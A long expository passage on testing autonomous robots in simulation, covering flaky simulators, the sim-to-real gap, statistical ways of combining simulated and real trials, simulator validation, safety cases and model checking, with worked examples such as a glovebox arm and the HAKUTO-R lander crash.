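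Much of the unintended variation comes from the physics engine, the part of a simulator that calculates movement and contact. Computers round the result of each sum, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. When calculations run in parallel, their order may change from run to run. A tiny difference in where a gripper touches a pellet can then change whether the pellet slips.

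Timing can also change the result of a simulated run. *Analyzing the Impact of Simulation Fidelity on the Evaluation of Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes 30 runs of one simulation of a car's controller with identical settings. The results varied even without simulated sensor noise, partly because the programs did not wait for one another and their computing times changed. A learned policy can add its own randomness. In *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions*, Valle, Ali and Arrieta (2026) tested a robot arm controlled by GR00T N1.7, an NVIDIA model that produces movements by transforming random noise. Given the same scene and instruction, the arm may grasp an object on one run and miss it on the next.

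Osikowicz and colleagues measured how common flaky tests are in two driving simulators. In CARLA, 43.6% of the scenarios they took from a standard benchmark gave inconsistent results, and collisions with other vehicles were among the results most affected. In MetaDrive, a simpler simulator, only three of 1,000 scenarios were flaky. The cars ran different driving software in the two simulators, so the simulators may not account for the whole difference. *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Amini, Naseri and Nejati, 2023) reports that between 1% and 74% of tests switched between pass and fail, depending on the simulator, the driving software and the requirement. In one example, a car avoided a bicycle on the first run and hit it on the second.

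The number of repeats a developer needs depends on how often the scenario fails:

| Chance of failure on each run | Repeats for a 95% chance of seeing a failure |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 20% | 14 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |

The five runs per field in the Oz study would therefore reveal most failures that occur in half of runs, but would miss a failure that occurs in 20% of runs about one time in three. The same calculation applies when a developer checks a repair. If a scenario used to fail in half of its runs, one pass after the repair is weak evidence that the repair worked, because the scenario already had a 50% chance of passing. Five passes in a row would happen only 3% of the time if the repair had made no difference.

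Repeating every scenario is wasteful if the aim is to find a first failure. Suppose 2% of scenarios are dangerous and the robot fails half of its runs in them. A developer who runs 150 different random scenarios once each has a 78% chance of seeing a failure. Running 30 scenarios five times each gives a 44% chance. It is better to try many scenarios once, then repeat those in which the robot failed or came close to failing.

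After a developer finds a failure, repeated runs can also help isolate its cause. Delta debugging removes parts of a failing test and checks whether the rest still produces the failure. The usual version relies on a single run at each step, so a chance pass can lead to the wrong conclusion. Valle and colleagues repeat the runs and compare the failures statistically. In their example, a small rover leaves its track at the 17th of 20 recorded positions. The program drops everything after the failure, then starts the rover halfway along the remaining route. If the rover still leaves the track in the same way, the program moves the start closer to the failure, and if not, it moves the start back. A route of four positions turns out to be enough to reproduce the failure.

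For a lift system, the rover and the GR00T arm, the shortened tests often reproduced the failure more reliably than the originals did, because unrelated random differences had less time to build up before the critical moment. This greater reliability makes debugging easier, but the failure rate of a shortened test doesn't measure how often the failure occurs in a full run.

Developers can also run each test in more than one simulator and look for failures that occur in all of them, as *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) proposes. This filters out many failures caused by one simulator's quirks, but it could lead developers to dismiss a real failure that only the most accurate simulator can reproduce.

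### A crater on the way to the landing site

All of these methods vary only the conditions someone has listed. In April 2023, the Japanese company ispace tried to land its first spacecraft, HAKUTO-R Mission 1, on the Moon. Its engineers had run "numerous landing simulations", according to ispace's *Landing Anomaly Identified for Future Mission Improvements* (2023), but the lander crashed.

The lander estimated its altitude as it descended and checked the estimate against a sensor. A software filter rejected any sensor reading too far from the estimate, to guard against a broken sensor. On the way to the landing site, the lander crossed the rim of a crater, where the ground fell away by about 3 km. The sensor correctly measured a sharp rise in altitude, but the filter treated the jump as a sensor fault, and the software ignored the readings from then on.

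The lander slowed to less than 1 m/s and estimated that it had reached the surface, but it was still about 5 km up. At 1 m/s, the rest of the descent would have taken well over an hour. The lander ran out of fuel and fell. It hit the ground at more than 100 m/s, according to SpaceNews.

ispace moved the landing site from a plain with few craters to the inside of Atlas Crater after the mission's critical design review in February 2021, partly to offer more to the customers whose equipment was on board. It concluded that the change had affected its plans for checking the software, and that its simulations had not adequately included the terrain along the route.

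One simulated flight over an accurate model of the new route would probably have exposed this fault. Thousands of flights over flatter ground would have missed it, even with every variation of engine thrust and sensor noise, because the ground never dropped far enough to trigger the filter. The filter was a reasonable protection against a broken sensor. To test it properly, engineers needed to simulate both a faulty sensor that reports a false jump and a working sensor that reports a real one.

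A glovebox team could make the same mistake if it moved an arm to a cabinet with a deeper floor and reused its old simulations. When the site changes, the team should review which conditions it varies, as well as run the tests again.

### Scenarios written by language models

Some researchers now use language models to propose scenarios, hoping that the models' general knowledge will produce situations that a random generator rarely would. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Model-based Testing of Industrial Autonomous Mobile Robots*, tested a wheeled warehouse robot made by PAL Robotics. They gave GPT-4.1, a model that can interpret images, a labelled map of a simulated warehouse, the robot's route and a safety requirement. The model generated tasks for two warehouse workers and turned the tasks into walking routes. After each simulated run, it received the positions of the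 robot and the workers and revised the walking routes to bring the workers closer to the robot. It did this four times for each scenario, then generated a new scenario meant to differ from the earlier ones.

The team compared this with the same model without feedback. On the route with the largest change, feedback raised the average number of times the robot ran into a person from 0.7 to 8.0. On another route, the average barely changed, from 1.2 to 1.3. Feedback also made the written scenarios more varied, but the simulated movements became more alike on all five routes. Developers who judged variety by reading the descriptions would have wrongly concluded that feedback made the movements more varied.

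In *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026) tested a simulated robot in room layouts that one language model wrote and another criticised. Both models were small enough to run on a laptop. The robot had learned by trial and error to visit numbered tiles in order while avoiding obstacles. The first model wrote similar layouts when the robot did badly and tried something new when it did well.

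The researchers generated 512 layouts with the language models and 512 with each of two random generators, then ran the robot 50 times in each layout. The robot completed fewer runs and had more collisions in the language models' layouts than in the random ones. In one of the worst layouts, a dense cluster of obstacles near the start led to 144 collisions over the 50 runs.

Some of this advantage may arise because the language models usually chose ten obstacles and twenty tiles, the most the rules allowed, while the random generators drew from a wider range. Fuller rooms are harder to cross, so a random generator that always used the maximum would have been a fairer comparison. The language models also covered less of the space, because they tended to arrange obstacles in lines, arcs and circles. Hodge and colleagues recommend using language models alongside random generation.

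Neither system could have produced a condition like ispace's crater rim unless the simulator already allowed it. The York models could change only the obstacles and tiles in a flat, circular room, and the GPT-4.1 system could change only what people did in a fixed warehouse. A language model might be more useful earlier, when a team is deciding which conditions its simulator should be able to vary.

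### When the search finds nothing

When a search finds no failures, it supports a claim about the range of conditions searched, the simulator used and the oracle (the check that decides whether a run failed). The strength of that claim depends on how the developer chose the runs.

If 3,000 independent random runs produce no failures, we can be 95% confident that failures fill less than about 0.1% of the space of simulated conditions. But 3,000 runs would still miss a fault 74% of the time if it needs four independent conditions at once, each with a one-in-ten chance. The 0.1% bound applies to the failure rate in use only if the runs sampled conditions as often as the robot will meet them.

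The same bound does not apply to 3,000 runs of falsification or adaptive stress testing, because each run depends on the ones before. If the smallest clearance such a search finds is 40 mm, a smaller one may exist in a part of the space it never reached. Developers can start the search from several different scenarios and check whether it reaches the same minimum each time. They can also plant a fault, as Hawkins and Alexander did, and check that the search finds it. The fault should be hard to find, since even random testing finds the easy ones.

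A useful report of a search that found no faults would give the quantities varied and their ranges, the method and number of runs, the versions of the robot's software and the simulator, and the rule for deciding that a run had failed. For the glovebox arm, it might state that in 3,000 random runs, with loads up to 14 kg and camera delays up to 200 milliseconds, the simulated arm never came within 10 mm of the window. A reader could then see that the runs did not cover a 15 kg load, and that a dropped pellet would not have counted as a failure.

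ANYbotics had its generated tests, but its engineers still found two new types of failure when they tried the current navigation software in the field. They then asked for simulated tests aimed at those failures. One engineer told Khatiri and colleagues that they would not release a navigation program without testing it with Surrealist. Another still wanted further real-world validation, partly to reveal unforeseen interactions.

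## When does success in simulation predict success on the real robot?

When a simulated glovebox arm completes 3,000 varied runs without touching the window, its developers learn a lot about the simulated arm, but they still need to know how much the real arm will differ from it. Engineers call this difference the sim-to-real gap. It can make a robot look better or worse than it is, depending on what the simulator gets wrong.

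### Where simulators depart from reality

Whether a gripper holds a pellet depends on the pellet's mass, the friction of the pads and exactly where they touch the pellet. Developers often have to estimate these because, as Gao and colleagues note, a camera image can show an object's shape but leave its mass and friction uncertain. If developers set the friction too high, the simulated gripper holds pellets that the real one would drop, which makes the simulated success rate too high; setting it too low has the opposite effect. In *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024) varied the mass of a drinks can and the friction of a gripper and of some drawers within plausible limits, which changed success rates by up to 15%.

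Training a policy in a simulator makes errors in the physics more likely to inflate its simulated results. The learning algorithm keeps whatever earns a high score, including movements that only the faulty physics allows. Li and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Kadian and colleagues in which simulated robots learned to exploit the simulator's handling of collisions, sliding along walls and taking shortcuts that would have stopped a real robot. A controller that never trained in the simulator has not learned such exploits, so faulty physics can lower its score as easily as raise it.

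Soft objects such as cables, gloves and bags are hard to simulate, and developers often leave them out. A cable that is missing from the simulation cannot snag, so the simulated result is usually better than the real one. In *PolaRiS*, Jain, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested policies only on tasks with rigid objects, and caution that soft bodies and complex contact remain difficult for current simulators.

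Unrealistic images can make a simulator overstate or understate how well a robot will perform. Perfectly sharp images overstate the performance of software that real glare or blur would confuse, as they did for the weeding robot Oz. But a policy trained on real camera images may fail in a simulator because the simulated images look unfamiliar. Jain and colleagues separated this effect from errors in the physics by mixing real and simulated parts in the same run. The policy's performance fell by about 25% across three tasks when it saw simulated images while the arm's movements were real, but did not fall when it saw real images and the movements were simulated. In Li and colleagues' simulator, one policy never succeeded with the simulated arm's original colours, but succeeded in 29.3% of runs after the team adjusted them.

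A simulation that leaves out delays usually overstates how well the robot will perform. The simulator can pause while the policy chooses its next action, but a real robot keeps moving. *Learning to Navigate Efficiently and Precisely in Real Environments* (2024) describes a robot whose policy makes three decisions a second. At 0.5 m/s, such a robot travels about 17 cm between decisions, so its last image is out of date by the time it acts.

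Simulated robots also do not wear out. This makes tests easier to repeat, but simulated results increasingly overestimate the real robot's performance as its gears and gripper pads age.

Some of these errors can cancel out. If unfamiliar images lower the success rate by ten points and a missing delay raises it by ten, the simulated rate will match the real one. A developer who improves the images will make the match worse, even though the simulator has become more realistic.

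### Ranking, rates and individual failures

A simulator can be useful without being accurate in every respect. Developers may ask it to meet any of three standards, each harder than the one before:

- Ranking: if one policy does better than another in simulation, it also does better on the real robot. This is enough for choosing which policy to develop.
- Rates: a policy that succeeds in 90% of simulated runs succeeds in about 90% of real ones. A reliability claim needs this.
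- Individual failures: when a simulated run fails, a real run from the same starting position fails too, preferably in the same way. Engineers need this if they want to replay an accident or predict which jobs will go wrong.

A simulator can rank perfectly and still overstate every rate, as in this invented example:

| Policy | Simulated success | Real success | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 75% | 20 points |
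| B | 90% | 60% | 30 points |
| C | 85% | 45% | 40 points |
| D | 80% | 30% | 50 points |

This simulator correctly ranks policy A as the best, but policy D fails in 20% of simulated runs and 70% of runs on the real robot.

The most common measure of agreement is the Pearson correlation, *r*. If *Rᵢ* is the real success rate of policy *i*, *Sᵢ* is its simulated rate, and *R̄* and *S̄* are the averages, then

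*r* = Σ(*Rᵢ* − *R̄*)(*Sᵢ* − *S̄*) / √(Σ(*Rᵢ* − *R̄*)² Σ(*Sᵢ* − *S̄*)²).

The correlation between simulated and real success is 1 when the points lie exactly on a rising straight line, and around 0 when there is no linear relationship. It is 1 for the simulator in the table, but it doesn't measure whether the simulated success rates match the real ones. In Kadian and colleagues' study, the correlation rose from 0.18 to 0.84 after the researchers adjusted the simulator, including the way robots slid along walls.

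Li and colleagues point out that *r* can also change drastically with small chance differences in the trials if all the policies have nearly the same real success rate. Spearman's rank correlation uses only the order of the policies, so it treats every swap of neighbours alike. If the simulator in the table had put C ahead of B, the rank correlation would fall from 1 to 0.8, whether their real rates differed by 15 points or by one.

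Li and colleagues therefore proposed the mean maximum rank violation, or MMRV. For each policy, they take the largest difference in real success rate between it and any policy that the simulator ranks in the wrong order relative to it. MMRV is the average of these differences. Swapping B and C gives (0 + 0.15 + 0.15 + 0)/4, or 0.075. If their real rates differed by only one percentage point, it would be 0.005. A low MMRV means that any policies the simulator misranks tend to have similar real success rates. Like the correlations, it does not measure whether the simulated success rates match the real ones.

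To check whether a simulator predicts individual failures, developers need paired runs, in which the simulated and the real robot start from the same arrangement. Suppose each succeeds in 40 of 50 runs. They might both succeed in 32 pairs, both fail in two, and disagree in the other 16. They would then agree in 68% of pairs, the same rate expected from two unrelated processes that each succeed 80% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). In this case, the simulator matches the real robot's success rate but is no better than chance at predicting which runs will fail.

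### From pasted backgrounds to scanned rooms

Li and colleagues built the simulator SIMPLER in an early attempt to rank policies trained on real data. They pasted photographs of the real scene behind the simulated robot and matched the colours of the arm and the objects. Across about 1,500 runs with two kinds of robot, the simulated and real results were strongly correlated. For six policies on one of the robots, the average *r* was 0.92 and the average MMRV was 0.056. A common shortcut is to measure how closely a policy's actions match recorded human ones. This predicted real results much less accurately, with an *r* of 0.31 and an MMRV of 0.375.

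However, the six policies were fairly easy to tell apart. Three of them were checkpoints of one policy, taken at the beginning of training, 15% of the way through, and at the end. Almost any reasonable simulator should rank those three correctly.

Researchers have since moved from pasted backgrounds to whole scenes reconstructed from video. For *PolaRiS*, a user films a room for two to five minutes. Software then fits many small coloured discs to the video until it can draw the scene from any angle, including that of a camera on the robot's wrist. A separate model of the surfaces handles collisions. Making a new scene usually takes less than an hour.

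Jain and colleagues built six such scenes at two universities and, in each one, ran every policy 20 times on the real robot and 50 times in simulation. The average *r* was 0.9, and the lowest for any scene was 0.81. By contrast, nearly all the policies scored between 90% and 95% on LIBERO, a popular simulated benchmark, though some did well on the real robot and others did poorly. LIBERO scores alone would have given a developer almost no basis for choosing between them.

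The good results depended on giving every policy extra training on about 350 simulated demonstrations, so that it got used to how simulated images look. The demonstrations came from other scenes and tasks, so they did not teach the policies the test itself. Without this training, the correlation was too low to rank the policies accurately, but too much training also made the correlation worse. The extra training matters little for choosing a policy but more for a reliability claim, because it produces a different version of the software.

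Other reconstructions give similar results for different tasks. *EmbodiedSplat* (2025) reports correlations of 0.87 to 0.97 for robots that navigate through scanned rooms. *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025) extends the approach to packing a soft toy and routing a rope. In one toy-packing case, both the simulated and the real success rate peaked after 5,000 rounds of training and had dropped sharply by 7,000. Some simulated rates differed from the real ones, but developers could still use the simulator to tell when to stop training. Each real comparison used only 16 to 27 runs, so chance may explain part of the mismatch.

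A test by researchers who compare several simulators is more convincing than one by the people who built them. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compares three simulators on nine tabletop tasks, using five recent policies, 11,800 simulated runs and 1,115 real ones. The team changed the lighting or image quality, the layout, the wording of the instructions, or the objects themselves, and ranked the policies under each kind of change. These are the averages:

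| Simulator | Rank correlation | Pearson *r* | MMRV |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIMPLER | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.128 |
| VLA-Arena | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.060 |
| REALM | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.030 |

SIMPLER's *r* was less than half the figure from 2024. The policies, tasks and robot were all different, so the simulator did not necessarily get worse, but its earlier score did not carry over to them. Averages also hide differences between conditions. VLA-Arena's ranking of the policies matched the real one exactly when the instructions changed, but had no correlation with it when the lighting or image quality changed.

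Five policies is also a very small sample. A random ordering of five would reach a rank correlation of 0.7 or more about 12% of the time. REALM's average is stronger evidence than one such score because it covers four kinds of change, but the team warns against treating the results as a definitive ranking of simulators.

The same experiment measured which kinds of change hurt each policy's performance most. On the real robot, unfamiliar objects hurt most, followed by changes of layout. REALM reproduced this order, but in VLA-Arena layout changes hurt far more than unfamiliar objects. Developers who relied on VLA-Arena might spend months on layout changes when unfamiliar objects were the bigger problem.

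### Video models as simulators

A learned video model can replace both the physics and the graphics of a simulator. It starts from the robot's first camera images. The policy chooses a movement, the model predicts the next camera images, and the policy responds to those. Nobody has to measure friction or build a model of the room, because the video model has learned from recordings how scenes usually change.

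In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), Google DeepMind compared the predictions of a model of this kind with more than 1,600 real trials of a two-armed robot, covering eight versions of a policy and five tasks. In familiar scenes, the model ranked the policies accurately, but the success rates it predicted were lower than the real ones. The team also edited the starting images to add distracting toys, new backgrounds and unfamiliar objects. For the best policy, the model correctly predicted that unfamiliar objects would hurt its performance most.

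The model simulated contact with small objects poorly, and in one run a new object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was touching something else. An invented object could make a good policy fail or hide a bad policy's mistake, so it is hard to predict whether this error would make a policy look better or worse. Each run also lasted only eight seconds, which is too short for many tasks.

Other learned simulators have given mixed results. Jain and colleagues tested an open-source video model called Ctrl-World and found that it often generated false events when the robot touched objects. Its MMRV was 0.22. *RoboWorld* (2026) reports much better agreement. Its ranking of eight policies closely matched RoboArena's real-robot ranking after only the equivalent of 100 hours of computing on one advanced chip. The match improved as the team included more varied rooms and tasks. *Interactive World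 Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) also reports strong correlations on four tasks, with 20 starting arrangements for each. However, those arrangements came from the range the simulator was trained on, so the result does not show how well it would handle unfamiliar ones.

There is much less evidence about individual failures. In the DeepMind study, the team searched generated videos for unsafe behaviour. In one, a person asked for a block in a hurry and the gripper touched the person's hand. In another, the robot closed a laptop with scissors lying on it. When the team set up both scenes with real props, the real robot did the same things. Such videos can therefore reveal real dangers, but the published examples do not show how many other predicted failures never happened, or how many real failures the videos missed.

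*RobotArena ∞* (2025) reports another small comparison in which simulation matched reality. Two policies put a carrot on a plate in both, and a third repeatedly failed to grasp it in both. The comparison covered only this task because recreating a scene exactly is so difficult. Real trials that start the same way can end differently, so no simulator can predict every individual result.

Developers can also run real trials with less human labor. *AutoEval* (2025) describes a system that automatically runs and scores tests on a real arm. Its results closely matched those of tests run by people, and it avoids errors from simulated physics and images.

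### Correcting a simulated rate with real trials

A simulator that overstates a success rate can still help to measure it if developers know how large the error is. Prediction-powered inference is a statistical method for combining many cheap predictions with a few true measurements. Developers run the simulator many times, repeat some of the same cases on the real robot, and use those pairs to correct the simulated average:

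corrected rate = simulated rate + average of (real result − simulated result) over the pairs

Suppose a simulated arm succeeds in 90% of 1,000 runs. In 50 separate paired trials, the simulated arm succeeds 45 times and the real arm 38 times. The average difference is (38 − 45)/50, or −14 points. Adding this to the 90% gives a corrected estimate of 76% for the real arm.

The real trials alone also give 76%, because the success rate in simulation was the same in the pairs as in the 1,000 runs. If the simulated robot had succeeded in 47 of the 50 pairs, that would suggest that the paired cases happened to be slightly easier than average. The correction would then be −18 points and the corrected rate 72%.

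The main benefit is a smaller margin of error. With *n* pairs and *N* other simulated runs, the 95% margin is roughly 1.96√(*V*/*n* + *W*/*N*), where *V* is the variance of the differences within pairs and *W* is the variance of the simulated results. *V* depends on how the two arms disagree:

| Evidence | Variance per trial or pair | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 50 real trials alone | 0.182 | 11.8 points |
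| With simulation: 7 simulated successes that really failed | 0.120 | 9.8 points |
| With simulation: 9 simulated successes that really failed, 2 simulated failures that really succeeded | 0.200 | 12.5 points |

In both simulated cases, the simulator overstates the success rate by 14 points, but a consistent error does much less harm than an erratic one because the correction removes it. When all seven disagreements go the same way, the 50 pairs give about as much information as 73 real trials. When there are 11 disagreements in two directions, the simulator adds no information, and the developers would do better to ignore it.

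Even an unlimited number of simulations would reduce the 9.8-point margin only to 9.6, because almost all the uncertainty comes from the 50 pairs. To halve the margin, the team would need about four times as many pairs.

*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* tests the method on a policy trained to put a tomato on a plate and then evaluated on about 120 objects, most of them toy kitchen items. With 60 paired objects and 700 additional simulated ones, the correlation between paired real and simulated results was 0.72. The 90% confidence interval narrowed from 18.7 points to 16, which saved more than a quarter of the real trials. For a more general policy, with a correlation of 0.59, the saving was over 20%. But when the team left out the hardest starting position, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and the simulator no longer helped.

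To get useful correlations, the team ran the simulator from 20 slightly different positions around each real starting point and averaged the results. Each average estimates how difficult a case is rather than predicting one particular outcome.

The method also assumes that the pairs are drawn at random from the same conditions as the other simulated runs, and that these conditions match real use. If engineers choose easy cases for the real trials because hard ones might damage the arm, the correction will be too small.

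Simulation offers little help with rare failures. Suppose the simulated arm succeeds in all of 100,000 runs, and the simulated and real arms both succeed in all 50 paired trials. The formula wrongly gives a margin of error of zero. The paired trials show only that the real success rate is at least 94%, the same as 50 successful real trials would show without simulation. Simulation can reduce the number of real trials needed to measure an ordinary success rate, but 50 real trials are too few to establish a 99.9% success rate, even with simulation.

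### Why training in a crude simulator can work better

In *Rethinking Sim2Real* (2022), Truong, Rudolph and colleagues found that training in a less realistic simulator can produce a policy that works better on the real robot. They trained policies to guide a four-legged robot through unfamiliar buildings using a depth camera. The more realistic simulator calculated the forces on the robot's legs 240 times a second, while theCRUDE one had no leg physics and moved the robot directly to its next position once a second.

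The team then tested the policies on Boston Dynamics' Spot robot in a furnished office lobby. For each method, they ran three separately trained policies on five routes, making 15 real runs. The policies trained in the crude simulator reached the goal every time. Those trained in two detailed simulators succeeded in 40% and about 67% of runs, and often got stuck near obstacles.

Truong and colleagues give two reasons. The crude simulator ran so much faster that a policy could learn from about ten times as much experience in less than half the time. The policies trained in the detailed simulators had also adapted to errors in the simulated leg physics. One policy for a smaller robot succeeded in 49.8% of runs in the detailed simulator where it was trained, but in only 22.3% of runs in another detailed simulator.

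This result is about training, where the simulator has to provide useful experience. It does not show that a crude simulator is better for testing, which requires reproducing the conditions in which the robot fails. Truong and colleagues could leave out the legs because Spot comes with its own controller for walking. If that controller let Spot slip on a wet floor, a simulator that moves the robot directly from place to place would not reproduce the failure.

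The simulated tests in the same study did not reliably predict real success either. The kind of policy that succeeded in 40% of real runs had scored 60% in a simulated copy of the lobby, while the kind that succeeded in 67% had scored 20%, so the simulation ranked them in the wrong order. Each kind had 15 real runs, so chance may explain part of this mismatch.

The finding has limits even for training. Truong and colleagues write that tasks such as handling objects with a dexterous hand still need detailed physics. *Learning to Navigate Efficiently and Precisely in Real Environments* argues that a robot also needs a realistic model of its own motion to navigate efficiently without stopping to compute its next move. The two papers are partly compatible, because Truong and colleagues' robots took more efficient routes after the team added movement errors measured on the real Spot to the crude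 simulator.

Developers should test a policy on the real robot or in a different simulator from the one it was trained in. In the training simulator, any exploits the policy learned there would still raise its score.

### Validating a simulator for a stated use

A simulator may be accurate enough for one question and useless for another, so engineers validate it for a particular use. For the glovebox arm, they might proceed as follows:

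1. State the question, the range of conditions and the largest acceptable error. For example, they may want to know whether the arm stays 10 mm from the window with loads of up to 14 kg, and accept an error of 2 mm in the simulated distance.
2. Check that the program solves its own equations correctly. A simulated pellet should take 0.32 seconds to fall half a metre, and using smaller time steps should hardly change the result.
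3. Compare separate parts of the simulator with measurements. Li and colleagues replayed recorded commands in SIMPLER and adjusted the stiffness and damping of the simulated joints until the arm followed the real path. With two less accurate settings, the MMRV on one task rose from 0.031 to 0.070 and 0.100.
4. Compare complete simulated runs with real ones, using trials that nobody used to adjust the simulator. Otherwise the engineers may only show that they can make it fit results they already know.
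5. Record the range in which the two agreed, and repeat the comparison after any change to the gripper, the cameras or the simulator.

The real trials in step 4 should include some failures. If the real arm succeeds every time, a simulator in which every trial succeeds will match its results perfectly.

NASA developed its standard for judging whether a simulation is credible, NASA-STD-7009, after the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003. During Columbia's last flight, engineers used a program called Crater to estimate the damage from insulating foam that had hit the wing. They estimated the foam's volume at 1,920 cubic inches, but the test data behind the program came from pieces of about 3 cubic inches. Crater predicted deep damage, and the engineers discounted the prediction partly because they believed that the program exaggerated damage. They had no test data to show whether it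 would overestimate or underestimate the damage from a piece about 640 times larger.

Under the standard, engineers first consider how much a decision depends on the simulation and how serious a wrong decision would be. They then rate the simulation from 0 to 4 on eight factors, including the quality of its input data, its uncertainty and its history of use. For validation, a simulation gets a low rating if it agrees only with simple reference cases. The highest rating requires agreement with data from the real system in its real environment. Engineers who use a simulation outside its limits must also warn decision-makers.

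The glovebox simulator could therefore get a high rating for predicting the distance between the arm and the window, once engineers had compared its predictions with measurements on a full-size mock-up. It would get a low rating for predicting whether a pellet slips from the gripper if nobody had measured the friction of worn pads.

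## How are tests, simulations and proofs combined to justify use?

An operator who wants to install a robot arm in a working glovebox may have simulated runs, impact tests, a mathematical proof and a few hundred physical trials. Each supports a different claim about the arm, and the operator has to explain in the safety case how together they justify using it.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

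A safety case consists of claims, evidence and arguments. The claims are what the operator wants others to accept, such as "the arm will not breach the containment". The evidence is test reports, measurements and proofs. The arguments show why the evidence supports the claims, usually by dividing a broad claim into smaller ones until a test or an analysis can support each one directly. A sceptical reader can then see which step to question.

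*Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, by Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026), sets out a University of York method for building such a case. Engineers start from the claim that a system is sufficiently safe throughout its working life. They divide this into a claim about safety within the operating conditions that the designers defined and a claim about what happens if the system strays outside them. To support the first, they identify the hazardous scenarios, write requirements that would prevent them and show that the system meets those requirements. They also make a separate argument wherever a reader might doubt the groundwork, such as whether the list of hazards is complete.

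The first three rows of this table follow the York guidance. The last two apply the same approach to other evidence for the glovebox arm.

| Evidence | What it can show | What the operator must also show |
|---|---|---|
| Physical tests | The robot met the requirement in the cases tried | The cases cover the operating conditions well enough, and the test site resembles the real one |
| Simulated tests | The simulated robot met it in many more cases, including rare or dangerous ones | The simulator is accurate enough for this claim |
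| Formal proof | A model of the robot has a stated property in every case the model allows | The property captures the requirement, and the model represents the robot |
| Bounding test on the containment | The containment withstands a certain load | Nothing the arm does can exceed that load |
| Record of use | How often the robot failed in past work | The software and conditions have not changed in a way that matters |

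### An arm heading for its own frame

Mulvana and colleagues applied the 2022 edition of SACE to the two-armed glovebox. The AI was hypothetical, so they could try the method without putting anyone at risk.

The researchers listed the decisions the software would have to make and worked out what could follow from each. They found a hazard: the arm could carry an object into its own mounting frame. So they required that the travelling arm "shall maintain safe separation" from the frame.

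Engineers cannot test this until they put a number on "safe". Suppose they choose 5 mm. If the arm can drift 6 mm from its path and the frame can be 5 mm from its modelled position, the planned path needs a clearance of at least 16 mm. The safety case could then divide the requirement into five claims:

1. Every planned path clears the modelled frame by at least 16 mm. Continuous collision checking can prove this for each path before the arm moves.
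2. The real frame is within 5 mm of its modelled position. Engineers have to measure this, and measure it again after maintenance.
3. The arm drifts no more than 6 mm with any permitted load. Simulation can help to find the worst poses and loads, but the evidence has to come from instruments on the real arm, including after its joints have worn.
4. The software has the right size and position for the object in the gripper, which may stick out further than the arm does. This needs tests of the camera system with scratched windows, glare and unfamiliar objects.
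5. If any of the first four claims turns out to be false, the arm stops before it hits the frame, or the frame and containment survive the blow. Fault injection can test the stop, and an impact test can cover the blow.

The fourth claim is probably the hardest to support, because it depends on machine learning. For requirements on the vision system, Mulvana and colleagues refer engineers to separate York guidance on machine-learning components.

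The team had not yet gathered such evidence, because it had completed two of the method's eight stages and verification is the last. It estimated that the project was about 40% complete, since much of the effort falls in the first three stages. It had also limited the work to four tasks because listing the situations that could arise in every task would have taken too long. The case therefore shows how to derive a requirement from a hazard, but it provides no evidence that a robot meets one.

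The team estimated that adding a safety case for the AI would at first roughly double the time spent on safety assurance. It also concluded that engineers cannot apply SACE after they have settled on the hardware, because the analysis may change the design. In this example, a designer might be able to mount the arm where it cannot reach its own frame, which would make most of the five claims unnecessary.

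### What model checking proves

In model checking, engineers describe a system as a set of states and the possible steps between them. A program then explores every state the system can reach and checks whether a given property always holds. If the property fails, the program usually lists the steps that led to the failure.

For a glovebox arm, the states might include "waiting", "gripping", "travelling" and "stopped", and the property might be that the arm never travels with its gripper open. The program could find a violation that happens only when an operator presses "stop" just as the gripper is closing, which might never occur in thousands of test runs.

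Probabilistic model checking also gives each step a probability and calculates how likely the property is to hold. The result depends on those probabilities, which engineers usually have to measure or estimate.

The model has to be small enough to search. If each of an arm's seven joints could take only 100 positions, the arm would have 100 trillion poses, even before the model included a pellet or a camera. Engineers therefore leave out most of the physics. A proof that the software always sends a stop command doesn't show whether the brakes work or how far the arm travels before it stops. Hawkins and colleagues advise engineers to use formal methods cautiously for autonomous systems and to combine them with testing.

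### Three answers about one handover

In *A corroborative approach to verification and validation of human–robot teams* (2019), Webster, Western and colleagues used model checking, simulation and physical experiments on the same task. Their humanoid robot, BERT 2, picks up an object and holds it out to a person. It lets go if it detects, within a time limit, that the person is looking at the object, has a hand on it and is pulling gently. The researchers wanted at least 95% of handovers to succeed for factory use and 60% for research.

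The three methods disagreed at first:

| | Model checking | Simulation | Physical experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| First result | Nearly 100% | 80% | 88% |
| After corrections | 88.0% | 87.8% | 88% |

The formal model left out the possibility of the robot dropping the object. The simulated robot dropped it in about 20% of runs, far more often than the physical robot did. To find the real rate, the team had the physical robot pick up and carry the object 100 times, and it dropped the object three times. Ten volunteers then did ten handovers each, and 88 of the 100 succeeded. In the 12 failures, the robot dropped the object twice, did not register the person's pull seven times and lost track of the object's position three times.

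The researchers used these results to correct the simulator. They gave the object and the robot's joints more realistic properties and made the simulated tracking system occasionally lose the object. By trial and error, they also lowered the simulated person's weakest pull from 5 newtons to 1. In the corrected simulator, 439 of 500 handovers succeeded.

The formal model was harder to correct. When the team entered the measured sensor error rates, the result was still nearly 100%, because the model let the robot keep reading its sensors until all three conditions were met. The error rates, however, measured how often a sensor spoiled a whole handover. Limiting the model to one reading per handover lowered the result to 90.0%, and adding dropped objects lowered it further to 88.2%.

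The last correction came from the simulation. In one of the 500 runs, the robot's motion-planning software did not respond in time, and the control program crashed because it had no code to handle the delay. Adding this fault to the formal model brought its result to 88.0%. If the real robot crashed equally often, 100 physical handovers would have only an 18% chance of revealing the problem. The researchers could not rule out that the simulation's heavy computing load had caused the delay.

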